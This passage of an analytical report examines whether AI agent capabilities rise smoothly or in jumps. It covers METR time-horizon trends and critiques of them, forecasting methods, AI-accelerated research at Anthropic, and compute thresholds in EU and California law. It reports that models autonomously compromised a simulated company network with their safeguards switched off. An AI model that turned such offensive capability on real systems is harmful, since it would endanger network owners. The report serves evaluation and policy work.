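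METR first timed human participants on the tasks, mostly professionals with about five years' experience. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. For 21 tasks it had no human times and had to estimate the length.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark based on human performance.

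Finally, METR fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. The chance that an agent with time horizon h completes a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. In the 2025 paper, agents' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes about 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

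### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, an increase of almost twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The o3 model was further above the trend than chance would easily explain, and it stayed there when they used continuous scores, so progress may already have been speeding up.

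In early 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks. Estimates of the doubling time now depend heavily on the period they cover:

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| Version 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| Version 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days |
| Version 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days |
| Update of November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

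Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days after the revision. The revision lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure agents' progress. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1 of the task suite. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The suite could therefore miss a jump, because a model far above 16 hours would get much the same reading as one slightly above it.

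*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

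Models did much worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because every design failed, this test can't show whether any model is close to producing a useful one. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

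Data from inside AI companies also suggest that horizons depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If regulators set a threshold at, say, an eight-hour horizon, very different models would therefore reach it depending on whose tasks they used.

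### Whether the method itself makes the trend smooth

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. It fixes the curve's slope, β, at 0.7 for every model, uses only each model's overall accuracy, and still finds much the same exponential growth. It also points out that the estimates for 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, relied on little data, since the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours.

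Readers tested the charge in replies to the essay. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, and horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, and got wider margins of error but a similar trend. The essayist then moved toward the view that the choice of curve doesn't matter much.

The METR employee explained the exponential trend differently. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, so small gains in score become large gains in horizon. One reader noted that o3 scored 66% overall, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, while the horizon roughly tripled from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5.

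METR fits the curve separately to each model, so the fit can't pull one model's horizon toward those of its neighbours. The fit also doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If a new model suddenly completed most of the long tasks, its horizon would jump. The choice of tasks probably does more to smooth the trend. The tasks differ in subject as well as length, so a model that suddenly masters one kind of work gains only a few points overall. Michaud and colleagues explain smooth loss curves in a similar way, as the sum of many small jumps at different times.

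Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In a March 2026 research note, METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the data and found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. With a logistic curve, a model's estimated horizon can even fall when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but this fell to nine when METR recalculated it as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length.

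The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

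Nguyen and Fithian raise a harder problem with the scale. They analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. A modest improvement in a model would look like a leap in the two-to-30-minute range.

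Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, takes the criticism further and argues that no scale measures capability in equal units, the way a thermometer measures temperature. Without such units, nobody can tell a big leap from a small step, which matters for the argument from sudden emergence. A true discontinuity would remain however the scale was continuously stretched, but a series of a few dozen models has only gaps of different widths, and a different scale could make a wide gap narrow. Nguyen and Fithian's own measure of ability, which doesn't use human time as its unit, gave almost the same picture as METR's chart, so progress looks fairly even on at least two reasonable scales.

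### Epoch's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested whether progress had sped up across several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is time and y is the score:

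| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest | A jump in level and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | A change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
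| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | A pace that grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured how well it predicted the following six months. It then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve performed best.

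Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the other models' trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

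This is the best evidence of a jump between successive frontier models, but it has two weaknesses. The reasoning split was the only curve designed to include a sudden rise in level, and the only one that used information about the kind of model. On each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves did about as well. The data are therefore clear evidence that progress sped up, but much less clear evidence that it jumped rather than accelerated smoothly.

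Even if the jump is real, it may mark a change in how developers built models rather than a threshold in agency reached at a certain size or amount of training. Epoch points out that, within the same few months as the jump, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation to answer each question.

When companies scaled up the new method after the first reasoning models, progress sped up but did not jump a second time, which supports this reading. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large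 jumps.

The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computation. The November update still shows tenfold growth, so the slowdown has not yet appeared on METR's tasks.

### Acceleration inside one company

Progress could also speed up because AI systems help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility with access to internal company information. Scores on AECI, an index Anthropic uses to track its models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

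METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further one (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, it had no decisive evidence about the cause, and outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

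If the rate of progress doubles, the capability curve gets steeper but has no gap in it. If AI research kept speeding itself up, though, the difference in capability between one release and the next could grow. For example, if capability followed a hyperbolic curve, proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), and a company released a model every three months, the models released 9, 6 and 3 months before t₀ would improve on their predecessors by 33%, 50% and 100%. The curve would still pass through every value in between, but the gaps between finished models would widen. No real system could follow such a curve all the way to t₀, and it is unknown whether AI research follows anything like it. Still, this is the clearest way continuous progress could produce the empty ranges that a natural threshold needs.

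### Sudden results on single tests

Some tests show far more abrupt changes than METR's trend. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in environments a model has to solve. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, so changing the setup raised the same model's score by almost 30 points.

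The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found an even sharper contrast in a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models compromised the network without help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models had to do original security research to get through it. But nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake had given them extra access at the start.

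Results like these are compatible with a smooth trend, because a steadily rising ability can cross one test quickly. METR's formula shows how quickly. For an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length to climb from 10% to 90%, its horizon must grow by a factor of 81^(1/β), which takes 6.3/β doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the climb takes this long:

| Steepness (β) | Doublings needed | Time needed |
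|---|---|---|
| 0.86, as on METR's tasks in 2025 | 7.4 | 27 months |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6 months |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3 months |

On METR's mixture of tasks, the climb takes more than two years because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. On a single task, agents usually go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding over a much shorter stretch of progress, and this happens at different times for different tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted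 curve.

The cyber range is a single long task, so its curve is probably steep. If β were 8, three months of ordinary progress would turn occasional success into near-certain success, and the gap between a company's model generations can easily be longer than that. The institute's other results also suggest a series of steps rather than one threshold. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April. The number of obstacles GPT-5.6 Sol overcame before it failed would be a better measure of how far behind it was than the final result.

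Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too fast to fit a curve as shallow as METR's. With a β of 0.86 and the same doubling time, going from 1% to 79% would take about three years. With a β of 4 it would take about eight months, which is roughly how long it took. The environments may be much more alike in difficulty for AI systems than METR's tasks are, or models may have improved faster on this kind of problem than in general, perhaps because developers worked on it. Scores from two dates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and only the scores of the models released in between could show whether performance jumped from one model to the next.

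A company with a network like the institute's faced little risk from GPT-5.6 Sol alone but considerable risk from its successor. A better-defended network would be breached by a later model on the same trend.

### Measuring a jump in months

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, needed a way to compare jumps in very different historical technologies. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), it expressed each jump as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that had arrived at once. The same can be done for time horizons, in months. If a model with horizon h₁ gives way to one with horizon h₂ after a period Δ, and D is the earlier doubling time, the new model is ahead of the trend by

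D × log₂(h₂/h₁) − Δ

The rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is a good case, because it surprised a forecaster who follows these figures closely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, when the record was about five. Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12. That is 1.26 doublings, and the size of the jump depends on which earlier trend one compares it with:

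| Earlier doubling time | Progress from 5 to 12 hours | Ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 8.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 3.7 months | 1.2 months |

Even these modest leads are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. This range overstates the uncertainty about the gap between the two models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. The choice of tasks is a larger source of doubt. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. With that lower estimate and a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.6 arrived almost exactly on trend.

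Most of the difference came from four research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On the other three, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 was probably very good at improving a program against a measurable target, and a few tasks of this kind had a large effect on its horizon.

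Opus 4.5 had also looked like a jump. A reader of *How to game the METR plot* first put its time horizon about four and a half months ahead of the trend. Judging by success rates directly, the reader then found the model about a month ahead on tasks of two to four hours, on trend on tasks of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on tasks of eight to 16 hours. The reader estimated that the model was one or two months ahead overall and that the rest of the jump came from the fitted curve.

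If Opus 4.6 was 2.9 months ahead of the old trend, a regulator who drew a line between it and Opus 4.5 could expect models on that trend to reach the same horizon within about three months.

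## Whether agent performance can be forecast before it arrives

Steady growth in time horizons lets forecasters estimate when agents will handle tasks of a given length. A sudden rise in agentic capability would upset these estimates only if nothing measurable predicted it. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly, but a simple formula predicts when. In grokking, the network changes gradually inside, but the improvement looks sudden to anyone who tests only its answers. Forecasting agents therefore depends more on finding a quantity that changes before their scores do than on how steep the rise is.

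### Predicting agent scores from ordinary benchmarks

Training compute alone is a poor candidate, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn it into capability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used ordinary benchmark scores instead. Their scaling laws are "observational" because they come from existing public models, not from new training runs. The method has four steps:

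1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families and eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
2. Compress the scores with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of the scores that best capture how the models differ. One such sum, close to an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three sums captured about 97%.
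3. Take a harder test and fit an S-shaped curve to the results of the weaker models only: score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α). Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three sums, the βs and α are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function.
4. Work out the three sums for the stronger models, read their predicted scores off the curve, and compare these with their actual scores.

Within each family, the first sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Model families therefore seem to share one scale of capability and differ mainly in how much compute they need to move up it.

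Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Curves fitted to fairly weak models predicted the rise in stronger ones well, including models released after the forecasts. The prediction was only roughly right on a further task, converting phonetic spelling, which Wei had used as a counterexample. The fitted curve for three-digit subtraction climbs from 10% to 90% over about a sixfold increase in compute (in units of Llama 2 training), while the curve for unscrambling words needs about a 160-fold increase. Ruan and colleagues could forecast both, so the steepness of the rise did not prevent prediction.

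Ruan and colleagues then tested their forecasts on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two early collections of agent tasks, with 27 models in all. They held out the top tenth of the models on each, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although the held-out models scored more than ten points above the rest. Programming scores had a large weight in both forecasts. These results cover only three comparisons, all with models from 2023. When the researchers fitted the AgentBench curve to only 80% of the models, it somewhat underestimated the others, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

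The method also needs the stronger model's scores on the ordinary tests, so somebody must already have trained that model. A developer can use it to predict the results of an agent test they have not yet run, but not how next year's models will perform.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes the compressed scores themselves, arguing that observational scaling laws confuse capability with size. It reports that a different statistical model predicts unfamiliar tasks better. In that model, there are three capabilities, and each rises with a language model's size along its own S-shaped curve. One of them, which matters for multi-step reasoning and tracking changing situations, is mostly present in the largest models. Agents probably depend heavily on this capability, and a forecaster with data only from small models could easily miss it.

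### From a release date to an agent score

Forecasting a model's performance before it is trained requires linking its general capability to something known in advance. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used pretraining compute. With scores from about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard mathematics, new models kept scoring above the curve because developers were getting better results from the same compute. They warn that a new kind of training could raise the curve for other tasks too, and none of their six benchmarks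 tests agents.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods, then forecast agents' performance. Each method starts from either training compute or release date and predicts the benchmark score either directly or through a measure of general capability. That measure is either the first sum from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

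To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues fitted them to the earlier models in a set of 38 and predicted the scores of the best later ones on six ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first sum | 10.5 | 8.2 |

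The agent forecasts used release date and Elo rating, a method that came second in the back-test, because both are public for almost every leading model. The back-test provides limited support for these forecasts because it included no agent benchmarks and few frontier models. Some of its test periods also lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts, made in February 2025, covered almost a year.

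Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems with simple scaffolding and 87% with the best available. The two forecasts differ because better scaffolding draws out more of a model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold Pimpale and colleagues built and 62.2% with the best public one.

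### How the forecasts turned out

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high. The 54% forecast needs a separate check because it assumed simple scaffolding. Human forecasters also overestimated progress, as the statistical method did. The median answer in a survey of forecasters was 88%. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

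Faults in the benchmark probably explain much of the overshoot. OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, recommended replacing it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had examined the problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, less than the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, who had fitted a curve with a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI also found that the problems and their solutions had leaked into training data, which raises scores because a model that remembers the expected solution can pass even a faulty test.

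On RE-Bench, the forecast erred in the other direction and was too low. The benchmark consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 equals an expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and expected agents to reach 1 around December 2026. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, very close to the human forecasters' median of 1.1. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their figure might be too low. METR, which supplied the scores, had put little effort into elicitation, and almost all the models in the data predated the shift to reasoning models. The result fell inside their 95% interval for reaching 1, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033, but a range of almost eight years is too wide to be of much use for planning.

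AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, also rose faster than the survey's combined forecast. Forecasters therefore overestimated progress on one agent benchmark and underestimated it on another in the same year. These errors are not evidence of a jump, because each compares a forecast with a score on a single date.

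### Why single tests are hard to forecast

Forecasts tend to be more accurate for averages over many tests than for any one test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, so no simple formula fits them all. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its past accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped curve. But past accuracy provides little information when all models still score at chance.

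Forecasts made from the start of an S-shaped curve are particularly unreliable. Suppose one model scores 1% on a test and another, with ten times the compute, scores 3%. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% after a further 1,300-fold increase in compute. If the first model's true score was 0.5%, the curve reaches 50% after only an 80-fold increase. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between 0.5% and 1% is five correct answers, which could easily be luck.

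Chance differences between training runs set another limit, since they can leave even a perfect forecast with only the odds of success.

### Fine-tuning weaker models as an early warning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get useful information from models that are still guessing. When they fine-tuned such models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it did with prompting alone, and more training examples moved its onset further down. They described this with the formula

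score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B, with E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

The score stays at a floor, B, until the model's pretraining loss, L, falls below a threshold, E(D), which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D. As the loss falls further, the score rises with slope A. Snell and colleagues fitted the constants to models they had fine-tuned on various amounts of data. They then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which models should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

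They tested this on the MMLU exam, math word problems, common-sense questions and judgments of grammar. They forecast the onset using only saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored close to chance on all four tasks without fine-tuning. They then compared the forecasts with the real onset in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and every forecast was within 0.1 nats. On MMLU and the common-sense questions, the onset was predictable even though it also appeared under a continuous metric, which means all-or-nothing scoring had not created it.

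The forecasts reached only about two to four times ahead in compute. The onset came at 4.3 times the compute of the models used to forecast it on MMLU, 3.9 times on the word problems, 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense. The compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to an estimate that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of very capable AI. At that rate, fine-tuning would give between six months' and a year's warning. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made forecasts a thousandfold ahead in compute, but for abilities that models had already begun to show.

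It is unclear how well this fine-tuning method would work for agents. In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't test the prediction because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. Tool use is the most promising component of agency to forecast, since training is known to lower the size at which models call tools well. Nobody has tried the method on persistent goal pursuit, and a forecast for one component would not show when an agent could combine all three.

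### Google DeepMind's case against large jumps

Extrapolation would be least reliable if general capabilities could jump suddenly. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. They do not assume smooth progress over calendar time, because AI systems may speed up the research.

Shah and colleagues draw part of their case from other technologies. AI Impacts found several historical leaps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but only after an extensive search, so the base rate seems low. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that in a field with many researchers, different teams work on different parts of a problem. If the parts depend on one another, a breakthrough in one has limited effect because the others still hold back the result. If the parts can replace one another,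 total progress is the sum of many separate gains, which is steadier than any one of them.

Shah and colleagues base the rest of their case on AI benchmarks. Average performance across many tasks is fairly predictable. In one study they cite, researchers predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point using a twentieth of the compute. Performance on single tasks does jump, but most jumps are smaller than 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step. They describe two, GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a task researchers had picked to be hard for language models. In both, training compute had increased about tenfold or more.

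Newer results on agents are less reassuring. For example, OpenAI's models suddenly succeeded against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Such results do not refute a claim about inputs, since OpenAI may have put far more compute and research into the later models. Shah and colleagues also accept that sudden gains will happen. They think these gains are manageable if they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow abilities, because a model's other weaknesses would still stop it from completing real tasks. But taking over a company network is already a long task with many different steps, so this argument is less reassuring for agents than for exam questions.

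The objection that Shah and colleagues find most compelling is that some level of coherence in reasoning might unlock several new capabilities at once. As a precedent, they note that asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain size. They reply that this size is just the point where one smoothly improving method overtakes another. They expect such threshold effects to be small because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely improve in sudden leaps.

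Their own point about bottlenecks gives critics a better argument. A breakthrough has little effect while other bottlenecks remain, but has its full effect when it removes the last one. Suppose an agent succeeds only if its planning, tool use and persistence all work, and its success rate is the product of the three. If planning and tool use each work half the time, raising persistence from 10% to 90% adds 20 percentage points. If they each work 95% of the time, the same improvement adds 72 points. A long record of modest gains would then be poor evidence that the next gain will be modest. Shah and colleagues report that the mathematician I. J. Good reached a similar conclusion in 1959. He thought no machine would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the transition to many excellent machines would be very short.

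This argument requires a large and sudden improvement in whichever ability comes last, but studies of planning, tool use and persistence have mostly found gradual gains. It also assumes that there is a last bottleneck. Agents that can finish a week's programming still fail at work that requires judgment, so removing one obstacle has so far exposed another. I therefore think gradual improvement is more likely for general capability, but the case for it is weaker for any single task that an agent must complete from start to finish.

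Even if Shah and colleagues are right, people outside an AI company could still be surprised. If AI systems do most of the research, capability could jump within a few months while still rising smoothly relative to the research effort. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety work too, but outsiders see only the releases. Better prompting or scaffolding discovered after a release could also raise a model's capabilities for everyone at once, with almost no new compute.

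## Whether a jump would give regulators a non-arbitrary line

Legislators have already drawn lines without a natural threshold, using round numbers of training computation. AI companies have added lines based on what a model can do in tests. A jump in agentic capability would help regulators only if it gave them a better line than these.

### The lines in use

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create such risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the European Commission can also decide on its own to designate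 a model as posing systemic risk, and it can amend the compute threshold as technology changes.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for such a decision. Several concern size or reach, such as the number of parameters or registered users, but the criterion on capability evaluations includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. European law therefore already treats some aspects of agency as relevant to risk, but sets no threshold for them.

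California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill whose threshold combined the same amount of computation with a training cost above $100 million.

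According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European figure at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded the Californian one. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that frontier training runs have doubled in size about every six months. At that rate, they take about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two figures. Ansari adds that the AI Act has no automatic formula for raising its figure, and cites a proposal to move it to 10²⁶.

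Company frameworks base their thresholds on capability instead. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement between the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on what to track, including autonomous action and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. California now requires its largest developers to publish such a framework, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

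| Rule | Trigger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Company frameworks | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Thresholds chosen by each company |

None of the studies of planning, tool use or persistence found a change at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, so both figures are fiat boundaries.

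### Why California's advisers accepted imperfect lines

Before California passed its law, the governor asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concede the main point of the continuity argument. "Most risks vary continuously", they write, whereas a threshold divides developers into two groups. A threshold also has to use something measurable, which is at best a proxy for the risk.

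They recommend thresholds anyway, because a law has to specify who owes which duties, and duties that suit a large company could overwhelm a small one. Other areas of law also set thresholds at points where nothing changes abruptly. American regulators give extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and they limit lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, although lead just below that limit is not harmless.

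Bommasani and colleagues argue that a threshold should fit the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can set the threshold by revenue or number of employees. If it fears misuse of a particular ability, it can use test results for that ability, and if it fears wide disruption, it can use the number of users.

Three practical considerations can weigh against this: when regulators can first measure a quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training computation has an advantage because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Test results are available only once a model exists, and its effects on society can be measured only after release. An earlier AI rule in New York shows why outside checks matter. It let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many concluded that it did not.

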